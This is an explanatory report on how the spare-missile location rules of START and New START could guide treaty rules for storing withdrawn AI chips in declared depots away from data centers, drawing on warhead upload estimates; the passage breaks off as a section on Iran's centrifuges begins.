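# Storing AI Chips Away from Data Centers: Lessons from START's Location Rules for Spare Missiles

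## What is a location restriction, and which AI chips could one cover?

A location restriction is a rule in an arms-control agreement about where a party may keep the weapons or equipment that the agreement limits. Two nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow, START of 1991 and New START of 2010, had such rules. Each listed the only places where a missile could be when it was not in a launcher, and START also required many storage sites to be at least 100 kilometers from the launchers they could supply. An agreement limiting AI computing could similarly require a state to store its reserve and retired chips at declared depots, which are storage sites that the state reports to the other parties and opens to inspection. These depots would have no means of running the chips and would be some distance from any data center.

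Suppose a state agrees to cap the number of AI chips it runs. To get under the cap, it crates 100,000 chips from one data center and moves them to a warehouse across the car park, leaving the data center's grid connection, cooling plant and network cables in place. The state has formally complied, since the cap applies only to running chips, but the other parties still need to know how quickly those chips could be running again. If it would take a year, they have time to notice, protest, and build up their own computing if protest fails. If it would take two weeks, a cautious rival would plan as though the chips had never been removed, and would have less reason to keep its own chips switched off.

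One real cluster is close to this size. *Colossus 2*, an entry in the research group Epoch AI's directory of data centers, describes the first phase of SpaceXAI's site in Memphis, Tennessee. That phase has about 110,000 Nvidia GB200 processors, a computing load of about 210 megawatts, and an estimated capital cost of $9.1 billion. At the same ratios, 100,000 chips would draw roughly 190 megawatts and cost roughly $8.3 billion. The warehouse in the example would therefore hold working equipment worth several billion dollars.

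### Chips, racks and halls

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor specialized for training or running AI models. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* gives Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium as the leading examples. A server is a computer that houses several such chips along with ordinary processors and memory. A rack is a cabinet of servers with its own power and network equipment, and it often arrives as one unit. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counts one Nvidia NVL72 rack as 72 GPUs, so 100,000 chips of that type would fill about 1,390 racks. A cluster is a group of racks on a network fast enough for them to share one job.

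A powered hall is data center space with electricity, cooling and network connections ready for racks. An empty one matters as much as the stored chips, because chips without power "just sit in warehouses", as Epoch AI puts it. A state that had stored 100,000 chips but given their electricity to somebody else would take much longer to put them back into use.

For missiles, deployed means in a launcher and ready for use, and non-deployed means anywhere else. The equivalents for chips are installed and stored. Chips in a rack that is bolted in place and plugged in but switched off are still installed. If an agreement let a state count them as withdrawn, the state could bring them back into use sooner than any chips in a warehouse.

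Three more terms come from the nuclear field. Upload means returning stored warheads to deployed missiles and, by extension, returning stored chips to service. Reconstitution is the larger job of rebuilding a working cluster from stored chips. Breakout means exceeding agreed limits before the other parties can respond. A state could also break out with newly made or undeclared chips, which a depot for declared chips would do little to prevent.

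The rule would also have to define which processors count as AI chips. US export controls already make such a distinction, and Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect an agreement to cover only certain chips and perhaps to exempt sites with few chips. They have doubts about exempting those sites because distributed training, in which separate sites work on one model, could let several groups of around 5,000 chips carry out a large training run together. For a depot rule, this means the concern is not limited to the hall the chips came from, since any powered hall with suitable equipment might take some of them.

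"Away from the data center" also needs a definition. Epoch AI treats neighboring buildings with the same hardware owner or facility operator as a single data center, using a rule of thumb that they be less than 10 kilometers apart. By that standard, a storage depot 8 kilometers from a data center could count as part of it.

### Spares, new chips and withdrawn chips

Chips sit in storage for different reasons, and the reasons bear on how strict a rule should be.

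Repair spares are the simplest case. Chips fail, and an operator loses less work if a replacement is already in the building. A spare also poses little threat when the data hall is full, because it can only be installed where a broken chip has been removed. A depot rule could therefore grant each data center an on-site allowance, a set number of spare chips that it may keep for repairs. If the allowances together equaled 2 percent (an illustrative figure) of the 20 million AI chips shipped by late 2025, they would total 400,000 chips, four times as many as in the example warehouse, although scattered over many sites.

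New chips awaiting installation are far more numerous. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that companies had bought the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025, but that only 12 to 16 million were running, depending on whether installation lags sales by two quarters or one. That leaves a gap of 4 to 8 million H100-equivalents. Not all of these were in warehouses near data centers, since Nvidia may record a sale while the hardware is still with a server manufacturer. The lag is also uncertain. CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, reported about three months from delivery to paid use in May 2025 and "within weeks" by late that year. Even so, most of the world's uninstalled AI chips are probably in this group, and they are on their way to a data hall for ordinary commercial reasons. Routing them all through a distant depot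 would burden every expansion and equipment replacement. Limits on how long a delivery may wait beside its hall and how many chips may wait at once would suit them better.

The argument for a depot is strongest for chips withdrawn under a cap or a halt. Their owner has promised not to run them, so it can't cite repairs or a construction schedule as a reason to keep them in a warehouse across the car park from an empty data center hall. No chips have been withdrawn this way yet, because no such cap or halt is in force. A modest cap might take a few hundred thousand chips out of use, and a halt that closed most of the world's clusters would take out many millions.

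Stored chips would also stay useful for some time. For leading chips from Nvidia's V100 onward, Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a chip's release and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. Better chips kept arriving during that period, so stored chips would presumably stay useful longer if an agreement also slowed the production of new ones.

The groups are hard to treat differently because a GB200 kept as a spare is physically identical to one withdrawn under a cap. An inspector could tell them apart only by serial numbers, delivery records and site paperwork. A state that wanted chips near its data centers would have an incentive to call them spares or new deliveries. Any lenient rule for those two groups would therefore need a fixed limit on the number of chips it covers.

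### How many chips there are

Counting chips is misleading because a recent chip does several times the work of an old one, so the usual unit is the H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* computes it by dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of Nvidia's H100. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, therefore equal about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The measure is based on specifications, and real performance can differ. The 100,000 chips in the example equal about 250,000 H100-equivalents.

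By late 2025 the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips, with a combined computing power of about 20 million H100-equivalents. The stock has grown considerably since then. Its computing power tripled during 2025, so about 13 million of those H100-equivalents were new that year, and Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that the capacity added each year grows about 2.5 times annually. If that rate has held in 2026, sales this year will add about 33 million H100-equivalents, bringing the world total to somewhat above 50 million by the end of the year. This figure is extrapolated from estimates whose ranges mostly extend by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. It also leaves out smaller chip designers and doesn't subtract retired chips.

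The largest single sites, as of late November 2026, were these:

| Data center | Owner | H100-equivalents | Power for computing equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,475,000 | 1,246 MW |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 1,019,000 | 824 MW |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | 818,000 | 1,037 MW |
| Prometheus | Meta | 770,000 | 676 MW |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 769,000 | 636 MW |

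According to these figures from Epoch AI, the example's 250,000 H100-equivalents are about a sixth of Colossus 2 and perhaps half a percent of the world's stock. But a cluster of that size would have been the largest in the world until June 2025, based on Epoch AI's list of record holders. The record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

The chips in the imaginary warehouse would also be a larger share of some countries' computing power than of others'. Since 2022, about 72 percent of AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data center in Inner Mongolia holds 81,000 H100-equivalents, a third of what is in the warehouse. A storage rule that allowed every party the same number of chips near its data halls would therefore affect the two countries quite differently.

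### The law as it stands

The original START expired in December 2009 and New START on 5 February 2026, so neither treaty's storage rules are still binding. They are useful only as worked examples. No agreement in force restricts where states store AI chips.

Governments do control the chips in other ways. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, tightening and loosening the rules several times, and several governments impose duties on developers who train models above a set amount of computing. An export control can determine which country a chip reaches, but not whether an idle chip inside that country is stored in a depot or beside a data center hall. A treaty to halt or limit AI development remains a proposal. MIRI's *Summary*, a 2026 post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants such a treaty, discusses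 what states would need for verification if their leaders agreed to one.

### Delay and detection

Storing withdrawn chips away from data centers could help the other parties in two ways. First, the distance could delay the chips' return to use, because somebody would have to load, drive and unload them. Second, a location rule could make violations easier to detect. If no withdrawn chip may be near a data center, an inspector who finds one there has found a violation and doesn't need to prove that anybody meant to switch it on.

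A location restriction can delay the chips' return to a data center or reveal their removal from storage without doing both. A depot 500 kilometers away that no inspector ever visits only adds travel time. If the chips are instead in a locked cage inside the data center, there is no journey to make, but the other parties could watch a camera on the door and see the chips as soon as they came out.

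What the other parties want in the end is warning. Let *T* be the number of days from the start of a breakout until the rebuilt cluster works, and *d* the number of days until they notice. Their warning time is then

*W* = *T* − *d*

In an invented example, rebuilding takes 30 days and the others notice on day 20, which leaves them 10 days to act. A depot that adds two days of trucking raises that to 12. A camera at the depot gate that lets them notice on day 1 raises it to 29, even without the extra trucking. If they were already certain to notice on day 1, the camera would add no time, and the depot's only benefit would be the two days of trucking. A depot's value therefore depends on how long the rest of the rebuilding takes and how well inspectors can already detect it.

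Work on verifying AI agreements has mostly focused on observation. Scher and Thiergart would have inspectors visit data centers, count the chips and install cameras, chiefly to ensure that declared chips do not leave. They prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centers because the chip supply chain is narrow and a covert site may be hard to find. MIRI compares the visits to those under START. A depot rule would conflict slightly with this scheme because chips would have to leave the data center, and the cameras at either end could not see them in transit.

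Chips that nobody has declared are a harder problem. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000, or roughly a third of the country's total. Even the low figure is more than the warehouse in the example holds. Depots wouldn't delay the use of those chips, because their owners would never send them to one. The rule could still help in one way. If it allows uninstalled chips only at a declared depot or within a data center's stated allowance, then a crate of them found anywhere else is a violation, whether or not anyone has ever run them.

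## What did START and New START require of stored missiles, and why?

Both treaties listed the permitted sites for stored missiles. START also imposed the 100-kilometer rule and capped the number of spares at each missile base. New START had neither of these requirements and relied instead on a limit on launchers, whether loaded or empty, backed by notifications and inspections.

The missiles at issue were mostly intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which are launched from silos, trucks or railcars. START's main limits applied to deployed weapons. After seven years, each side could have at most 1,600 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, with at most 6,000 warheads attributed to them. START's text, *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1991), set no overall limit on stored missiles, but it capped those for mobile launchers at 250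 per side, of which no more than 125 could be for rail launchers. According to the US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty Text*, this cap was the only rule in START that forced either side to destroy missiles. A side that gave up a silo could keep the missile from it, so the treaty needed rules about where that missile could go.

### The listed sites

Paragraph 9 of START's Article IV listed ten kinds of site where a spare missile could be:

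- maintenance facilities of ICBM bases
- submarine bases
- loading facilities for ICBMs
- loading facilities for submarine missiles
- factories
- repair facilities
- storage facilities
- facilities for converting or eliminating missiles
- test ranges
- space launch facilities

A missile could also be in transit between these sites for at most 30 days per trip. Without this limit, a side could have kept missiles in transit indefinitely.

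US officials said the list was meant to help verification, since a missile found anywhere else would be a violation in itself. They spelled out this reasoning for a related rule on the first-stage rocket motors of mobile missiles, which also had listed locations. A single motor at an unlisted site would have broken the treaty.

Paragraph 8 also limited each side to 50 storage and repair facilities for missiles. START set fixed quotas for inspections, so without this limit a side could have spread its missiles across so many sites that inspectors would rarely visit any given one. If inspectors had ten visits a year, for example, they could see each of ten sites annually, but each of 50 sites only once every five years. Neither side had more than ten such sites in September 1990, so the limit left room for a fivefold increase.

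Once a side had converted or eliminated all the ordinary launchers for a type of missile, that type counted as retired, and the side could store its missiles anywhere, except that mobile ICBMs stayed under the location rules even after retirement. The officials gave no reason for this exception when they discussed the list. Presumably a silo missile was of little use without a silo, while a truck launcher would have been easier to build or hide than a silo.

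### The 100-kilometer rule

Paragraph 11 set a minimum stand-off distance of 100 kilometers. Factories, repair sites, storage sites, loading sites and elimination sites for a given type of ICBM had to be at least that far from any silo base, rail base, road deployment area or test range for the same type. They also had to be that far from sites where spare mobile launchers for the type might be, such as launcher factories and launcher storage sites.

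At existing sites, the rule applied only to missiles and silos of the same type, so a side could store missile A right beside the silos for missile B. Article V limited this loophole by banning launchers that could fire another type of missile without conversion. The rule for new sites was stricter. Any new facility that could hold silo-based ICBMs of any type had to be 100 kilometers from every silo base, as did any new storage site for the equipment that lowers missiles into silos.

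Several existing Soviet sites didn't fit, and the negotiators wrote exceptions for them:

- Two storage facilities, at Khrizolitovyy and Surovatikha, were less than 100 kilometers from areas where the Soviet Union deployed the same type of missile. An agreed statement let them stay.
- A training facility at Plesetsk was too close to a test range. It also stayed, with an extra limit on the number of launchers there.
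- Stores that had held intermediate-range missiles, which an earlier treaty had abolished, could become ICBM stores even if they were within 100 kilometers of a silo base or test range. The ICBMs in them could not be of a type specified for that base or range.

The distance rule therefore bent to fit the buildings that were already there. It was strict mainly about what either side might build later.

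In the START analysis, officials described most of these restrictions as a way to hinder rapid reload by keeping spare missiles away from launchers. The clearest example is the rule that test ranges and space launch facilities had to be at least 100 kilometers from ICBM bases and deployment areas. Each side could have up to 35 missiles at its test ranges, falling to 25 after seven years. If a test range had adjoined a missile base, those missiles would have been a legal reserve next to the launchers. The officials wrote that this would have "severely undercut" the small caps on spares at the base.

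They offered no calculation behind the figure of 100 kilometers, and the distance alone seems unlikely to have achieved much. A transporter would cover it in four hours at an average of 25 kilometers an hour, or two hours at 50, which is a short delay for a side that has prepared. Distance mattered more when combined with the limits on what could be waiting at the base when the first missiles left.

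The rule did not apply to submarine missiles, which could be stored at the submarine base itself. A parallel rule kept bomb and cruise missile stores 100 kilometers from certain air bases, but the US officials wrote that it had little practical effect. The Soviet side had insisted on it for symmetry with the missile rules, and the treaty had no specific provision for verifying it.

### Spares and loading equipment at the bases

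Some missiles had to be at the bases, because missiles need maintenance and replacement. START allowed this in small numbers. A base for mobile ICBMs could have two spares of each type at its maintenance facility, and had to store them separately from any spare launchers there. A silo base had a choice, which could differ from base to base:

| | Spare missiles of each type | Sets of silo-loading equipment for each type |
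|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Option 2 | 4 | 2 |

Under either option, a base can begin by refilling two silos for each type of missile, if each set of equipment can load one missile at a time. Under the first option, the base runs out of missiles after loading two silos, leaving four sets of equipment unused. Under the second, it has only two sets of equipment, so the other two missiles have to be loaded later. The officials explained that the choice accommodated existing Soviet practice. American bases already had only two spares of a type.

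This is close to the on-site allowance that a depot rule for chips would need. It also covered tools as well as spares. START likewise limited transporter-loaders, the vehicles that carry missiles to road-mobile launchers and load them. Each side could have two for each type of missile in each deployment area or test range, six elsewhere, and 30 in total. START banned transporter-loaders for road-mobile missiles with several warheads and for rail launchers.

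These rules supported a ban on rapid reload, which meant refilling a silo less than 12 hours, or a mobile launcher less than four hours, after a missile had been launched or removed. In paragraph 16 of Article V, each side promised not to conduct rapid reload and not to produce, test or deploy systems for it.

The ban by itself would have been difficult to check, because a side could obey it throughout peacetime and break it in the first hours of a war, when no inspectors would be present. The limits on spares, loaders and distances gave inspectors things they could count or measure beforehand. These limits did not make reloading impossible, and START did not prohibit slower reloading, so a silo crew could take 13 hours without breaking the ban.

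Officials said the limits on spare missiles and launchers were meant not only to prevent reloading but also to stop a side from adding to its deployed force with equipment that didn't count toward the main limits. Spare mobile launchers were the obvious risk, because a side could put a spare missile on one and have a new deployed weapon without first firing an existing missile. START therefore capped spare mobile launchers at 110 per side and at two per missile type at each base's maintenance facility. The requirement to store them separately from spare missiles served the same purpose.

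Article III of START also counted a deployed launcher as containing a missile even when it was empty, so a state could not lower its total by removing a missile from a silo and leaving the silo in working order. The state in the car park example does very nearly the same thing with its chips, and under START that would not have counted as a reduction.

### What New START kept and what it dropped

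New START's negotiators wanted a simpler and cheaper system. *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* (2010) allowed spare missiles in the same kinds of places as START had and kept the 30-day limit on transit. Its Article IV omits most of START's other storage rules.

| Subject | START | New START |
|---|---|---|
| Places for stored missiles | Ten listed kinds of site | The same kinds of site |
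| Distance from launchers | 100 km for most ICBM sites | None |
| Spares at a mobile ICBM base | Two per type | No cap |
| Spares at a silo base | Two or four per type | No cap |
| Transporter-loaders | 30 in total | No cap |
| Storage and repair sites | 50 in total | No cap |
| Time in transit | 30 days | 30 days |
| Rapid reload | Banned, with time thresholds | "Should not be pursued", with no definition |
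| Empty launchers | Deployed launchers counted as loaded; at most 110 spare mobile launchers | Counted within a limit of 800 launchers and bombers |

The text of New START allowed any number of spare missiles at submarine bases and at the maintenance facilities of ICBM bases. Some accounts suggest otherwise, including the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, which places spare missiles at specified facilities "away from deployment sites". "Away from operating bases" is a fair description of START, which allowed only small numbers of spare missiles at the bases, but a poor one of New START.

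Under New START, the main protection against breakout moved from the missiles to the launchers. The treaty set three limits for each side: 700 deployed missiles and bombers, 1,550 warheads on or counted for them, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. According to the US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, the presidents first agreed to limit only delivery vehicles and warheads, and the negotiators later added the limit of 800 to restrict each side's ability to "break out" with launchers and bombers held in reserve.

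A side with 700 deployed missiles and bombers could have at most 100 more launchers and bombers. Even with 2,000 spare missiles, it could add no more than 100 delivery vehicles without building new launchers or bombers, and satellites have a fair chance of spotting a new silo. The real reserve would usually be smaller, because the limit of 800 also included test launchers and equipment under repair. The limit did not cover stored warheads, which a side could add to missiles already in place.

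Under New START, removing a missile from its launcher made both non-deployed. The missile no longer counted toward the limit of 700, but the launcher still counted toward the limit of 800. The United States used this rule to leave 50 silos empty but "kept warm" for 50 stored missiles, as the Federation of American Scientists' *New Data Shows Detail About Final Phase of US New START* describes. START would have counted those silos as if they still held missiles.

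The looser rules on spares depended on better information about them. Each missile had a unique identifier, a serial number that inspectors could read. If a missile traveled in a sealed canister, its owner had to repeat the number on the outside so that nobody needed to open it. The canister counted as a missile from when it left the plant where it was loaded until the missile was launched or removed for elimination. A shared database recorded the numbers, types and locations of limited items, as the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* explains, and the two sides updated it through notifications. Each side had to report any change in a missile's or launcher's status within five days. It also had to give 48 hours' notice before a solid-fueled missile left the factory, which let the other side point its satellites at the right place.

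One speaker at a Senate hearing in February 2026 put the total number of notifications at 25,000, according to a transcript from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026).

Inspectors then checked some of the notifications. Each side could make 18 short-notice inspections a year. Ten were Type One inspections, at bases for ICBMs, submarines and bombers, and covered both deployed weapons and spares. The other eight were Type Two inspections, at sites with only non-deployed equipment. In a Type Two inspection, inspectors compared the missiles present with the declared data and confirmed that there were no undeclared ones. They could also visit sites that the other side had taken off the list, to check that it had not secretly put them back into use.

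New START's monitoring system was in some respects less extensive than START's. Under START, US monitors were permanently stationed at the Votkinsk missile factory, but New START did not continue this. The newer system was also easier to suspend. Russia announced in February 2023, three years before the treaty expired, that it was suspending implementation. Rules that rely on notifications and visits lose much of their force after a suspension, but physical changes, such as filling a silo with concrete, remain in place.

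### Ford's objection

On 26 April 2010, less than three weeks after New START was signed, the arms control analyst Christopher Ford criticized its lack of a cap on spare missiles. In *Does "New START" Fumble Reloads and Rail-Mobile ICBMs?* (2010), he concluded from the treaty's definitions that each side could apparently own as many ICBMs as it liked, provided they weren't in launchers. The limit of 700 covered deployed missiles, and the limit of 800 covered launchers rather than missiles. Warheads on stored missiles did not count either.

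Ford granted that this might not matter much for silos, because their locations are known and each side watches the other's closely. Soviet planners had, however, prepared to decontaminate and reload silos over several days. Ford worried more about mobile launchers. A crew might reload one in under four hours, a possibility recognized in START's own definition, and Russia was building mobile missiles while the United States had none. As Ford read the treaty, a Russian launcher could travel with a reload vehicle and any number of nuclear-armed spares.

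Ford also worried about railcars. The treaty's protocol defined a mobile launcher as a launching mechanism on a "self-propelled device". A railcar needs a locomotive, so it arguably fell outside the definition and perhaps outside the treaty's limits. Ford said he hoped he had misread the text, and he invited the administration to publish a rebuttal on his website.

The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Treaty with Russia on Measures for Further Reduction and Limitation* (2010) rejected the claim that rail-mobile missiles would escape New START's limits. The limits of 700 and 800 used the term "ICBM launcher", which meant any device intended or used to contain, prepare and launch an ICBM, so a railcar that did those things counted. The Secretary of Defense told the committee that the treaty didn't mention rail launchers because neither side had any deployed. Russia had once had 36 and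 had eliminated the last in 2007.

The committee conceded, however, that provisions that used the term "mobile launcher", including some on notification and inspection, would not have covered a new rail system automatically. The Secretaries of State and Defense replied that the two sides would work out arrangements in the treaty's joint commission. The committee thought a Russian return to rail launchers highly unlikely, but still recommended that the Senate formally record the US interpretation when it approved the treaty.

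There is less of an official answer on reloads. The nearest seems to be the administration's account of New START's Fifth Agreed Statement, which it sent to the Senate in May 2010. In the statement, the two governments agreed that systems for rapid reload were unwarranted and that neither should pursue them. According to the New START analysis, both sides considered rapid reload unlikely and so could agree on a broad statement ruling it out. They understood the term in much the same way as in START, but extended it to submarine launchers. However, "should not be pursued" is weaker language than START's undertaking, and New START did not include START's limits on spares and loaders.

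The Arms Control Association also argues that spare missiles are less of a worry when the treaty limits empty launchers. This argument answers the concern about breakout but not the one about reload, because a reload uses a launcher that has already been counted and has already fired. The limit of 800 restricts how many missiles a side can have ready at one time, but not how many it can fire one after another.

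Ford's argument leaves out the location rules. Article IV addressed stored missiles in themselves, which he supposed nobody had thought to do. It allowed a spare missile to be only at a listed site or in transit between sites. A truck of spares trailing a launcher through the forest for months would have met neither condition, so it would have broken the treaty in peacetime. But Russia could lawfully have stockpiled spares at a base's maintenance facility, declared each one, and driven them out to the launchers in a crisis. Ford's objection therefore still holds in part. The list of sites would have kept the spares visible, but without a cap or a stand-off distance, Russia could have kept many of them close to the launchers.

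How much this mattered depended on whether anyone expected a nuclear war to last long enough for a second round, and the negotiators of 2010 evidently did not. The United States also had less reason to press for strict limits on Russia's stored weapons because it wanted a reserve of its own. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee saw an advantage in the treaty leaving stored warheads unlimited, since the United States could return some of them to its missiles and bombers if a warhead type failed or relations with Russia collapsed.

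The committee judged the treaty by the standard of effective verification, which Ambassador Paul Nitze had defined in 1988 as the ability to detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side the benefit. This is the same idea as warning time, *W* = *T* − *d*. START's stand-off distance and limits on loading equipment were meant to lengthen *T*, while New START's notifications and identifiers worked almost entirely by shortening *d*.

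### Reload and reinstallation

Much of START's storage regime dealt with reloading launchers, which has no counterpart in computing. A missile is used once, and a spare can then be loaded into the empty launcher, so a force with 100 loaded launchers and 300 spares could in principle fire 400 missiles. Every spare adds to the total, however few launchers there are, as long as the launchers and their crews survive. START's negotiators therefore cared about how far spares were stored from launchers and how many hours reloading would take.

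A chip isn't used up when it runs. It stays in its rack and goes on working, sometimes for years, and nothing about running it creates a vacancy. If a state has *S* stored chips and *E* empty places with power, cooling and network connections, the number it can add is

min(*S*, *E*)

An owner with 300,000 stored chips and 100,000 empty places in its data centers can add only 100,000 chips. The other 200,000 can't add to its computing power until somebody builds more halls. Stored chips have two other uses, though neither is much like firing a second salvo of missiles. They can replace chips that fail, which lets a cluster run longer at full strength. An owner might also swap old chips for newer ones, which would raise the computing power of a hall that was already full.

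US officials also said START's limits were meant to stop a side from adding stored weapons to its deployed force, and this purpose is the closer parallel for chips. Adding stored missiles requires empty launchers, so New START limited launchers. Adding stored chips requires an empty hall with power. Distance is still relevant, because stored chips have to be moved before anyone can install them. But START's 100 kilometers concerned reloading within 4 or 12 hours, and whether a similar distance would matter for chips depends on how long the rest of the installation process takes.

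## Did keeping arms and equipment in storage slow their return to use?

Storage has slowed the return of arms and equipment to use, or planners expected it to, but transport from the storage site was rarely the main cause of delay. The evidence comes from three cases: the nuclear warheads that the United States and Russia hold in reserve, the uranium centrifuges that Iran took out of service under the 2015 nuclear deal, and the tanks and guns that European armies put into fenced depots under a 1990 treaty. Nobody has timed returns from two different distances under otherwise equal conditions, so no case isolates the effect of distance. Much of the evidence is also forecasts by people with a stake in the answer.

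### Stored warheads

New START did not limit the number of stored warheads or where either side kept them. *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* (2026) puts the US stockpile in February 2026 at about 3,700 warheads, with roughly 1,770 deployed and 1,930 in storage.

Most US missiles have room for more warheads. According to the Congressional Budget Office's *The Potential Costs of Expanding U.S. Strategic Nuclear Forces* (2020), a Trident submarine missile can carry eight but carried 4.2 on average, and a Minuteman III, the US silo missile, can carry three but carried one.

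The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the United States could go from about 1,900 deployed warheads to 3,000 within a few years, if enough warheads of the right types were available. This would cost the Defense Department about $100 million once, or roughly $100,000 per added warhead. The office based that figure on what the department had spent removing warheads from missiles, and left out any cost of making new warheads. It did not estimate how long the work would take for each type of missile.

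Knox (2026), in *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits*, did give separate times for the United States:

| Carrier | Warheads that could be added | Expected time | Main cause of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bombers | 480 | Weeks | Moving weapons from a depot to the bases |
| Submarines | 950 | About six months | The patrol schedule |
| Silo missiles | 400 | Several years | Shortages of workers and facilities |

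Knox wrote for the Union of Concerned Scientists, which wanted both countries to keep to New START's limits. The National Institute for Public Policy (2025), a think tank that favors upload, gives similar times of months for Trident and three to four years for Minuteman. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Knox took the times for both missiles from a single 2025 work by an analyst named Howe, and the Institute says only that its own times are "reportedly" possible.

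The bomber weapons come closest to a test of distance, because the United States keeps about 300 at bomber bases and the other 480 in an underground depot in Albuquerque, New Mexico. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* estimates that crews could load the weapons at the bases onto aircraft within days or weeks. Knox expects trucks to bring the others from Albuquerque within weeks. But Knox's estimate covers only delivery to the base, while the Federation's includes loading, so the difference between the two doesn't measure how much time the journey adds.

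Each drive would take only a few days. Minot in North Dakota, one of the bomber bases, is about 1,500 kilometers from Albuquerque in a straight line. But moving all the weapons could take weeks because of the number of trips. Suppose, for illustration, that a convoy carries 20 weapons and needs six days for a round trip. Moving 480 weapons would take 24 trips, or 144 days with one convoy and 24 days with six. Halving the length of each trip would save 72 days with one convoy and 12 with six. Distance therefore matters most when the owner is short of suitable vehicles.

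Storage location has also helped decide which weapons count as deployed. The Moscow Treaty of 2002 limited deployed warheads but had no counting rules. The US government told Russian negotiators that it would count weapons stored at bomber bases along with those on missiles and aircraft, which left out weapons in central depots. The Budget Office noted that this count roughly matches what the United States could use within a few weeks in a crisis. An agreement on chips could likewise count any chip stored beside a powered hall as installed.

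Submarine warheads have a much shorter distance to travel. Analysts believe the United States keeps much of its reserve next to its two submarine bases. The work takes six months because the submarines have to return to port in turn before crews can open the missiles. Transport adds to that time only if the rest of the work has to wait for it. Warheads stored in a depot across the country could travel while the submarines were still at sea, so the last submarine would be ready on the same day.

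Adding warheads to the silo missiles would take longest. The Federation says about half of the 400 missiles could carry three warheads, so adding 400 warheads would mean opening about 200 silos, or roughly one a week over three to four years. Even a full day's drive from the storage bunker would be a small part of each week. The Federation and Knox disagree about which missiles can carry three warheads, but both put the maximum for the whole silo force at 800 warheads. They also agree that labor is scarce, and a modernization program that is already late needs many of the same workers.

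Refilling the 50 silos that the United States emptied but kept in working order would also be slow. The Federation expects it to take several years, even though the missiles still exist. Removing and storing those missiles cost an estimated $20 million, and the Budget Office thought putting them back might cost about the same. It also warned that returning them to the silos could leave too few missiles for the testing program.

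Some warheads would need parts before they could return to use. The United States removes short-lived components from its inactive warheads, and a returning warhead may also need fresh tritium, a radioactive gas that decays over time. How long this takes depends on the warhead's condition and the supply of parts. A warhead would need these parts whether it was stored at the missile base or far away.

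Warheads and chips also probably differ in whether stored items or empty places run short first. By the Budget Office's count, US missiles and bombers could carry about 4,600 warheads if fully loaded, while the stockpile held about 3,800. With about 1,900 deployed, there were some 2,700 empty places for at most 1,900 stored warheads, so the limit in the formula min(*S*, *E*) was *S*, the stored items. For an owner with more stored chips than empty places, the limit would be *E*, the empty places, and moving the surplus chips farther away would do little to slow the owner's return of chips to use.

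Much less is public about Russia. Knox expects the same order there, and estimates that Russia could add 386 warheads to bombers in weeks, 352 to submarines in months and 376 to land missiles in years. Some analysts think Russia could add thousands more, because it can make warheads quickly and discloses little. A storage rule would not slow the production of new warheads.

### After New START expired

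New START's expiry on 5 February 2026 removed the legal limit on upload, but neither government appears to have announced an upload, so the estimates are still forecasts.

*(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026), a podcast episode from that week, mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. At the end of that period, the Russian newspaper article *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (Kommersant, 2026) reported that Moscow had offered to keep the old limits and that Washington had declined to hold talks under current conditions.

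The War Zone's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads* describes the US Air Force's readiness to add warheads to its Minuteman missiles if directed. In March 2026 the Air Force Nuclear Weapons Center listed a test of an unarmed Minuteman III under a headline about multiple reentry vehicles, the shells that protect warheads on the way down. Such a test shows that the hardware works, but gives little evidence of how fast crews could fit it to hundreds of missiles.

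Diplomacy resumed in November. *US tests nuclear-capable missile before Trump, Xi, Putin summit* (Cook, 2026) reported a White House statement that the three leaders would discuss limits on nuclear weapons. *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), an article for the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reported that they agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks, which is well short of new limits.

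Two of the American options involve equipment that never went into storage. To comply with New START, the Air Force altered 30 B-52 bombers in its active fleet so that they could carry only conventional weapons. Scappatura and Tanter (2026), in *AFTER NEW START*, cite an Air Force estimate that reversing this would cost about $4.5 million, or $150,000 per aircraft. An official in the B-52 program called the work "relatively easy". A December 2024 law allows the Air Force to reverse the changes by the end of 2029 but doesn't require it to.

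The Navy also disabled four launch tubes on each of its missile submarines. Congress has provided $62 million for conversion work after 1 March 2026, and the Federation expects reopening the tubes to take several months, if not years. None of that time is for transport, because the tubes are already inside the submarines. Moving a bomb from Albuquerque to a bomber base would probably take less time than reopening one tube.

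### Iran's centrifuges

A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas to concentrate the isotope that reactors and bombs use. Like a chip, it can run for years and needs a prepared place with power. It also needs pipes that connect it to other centrifuges in a group called a cascade.

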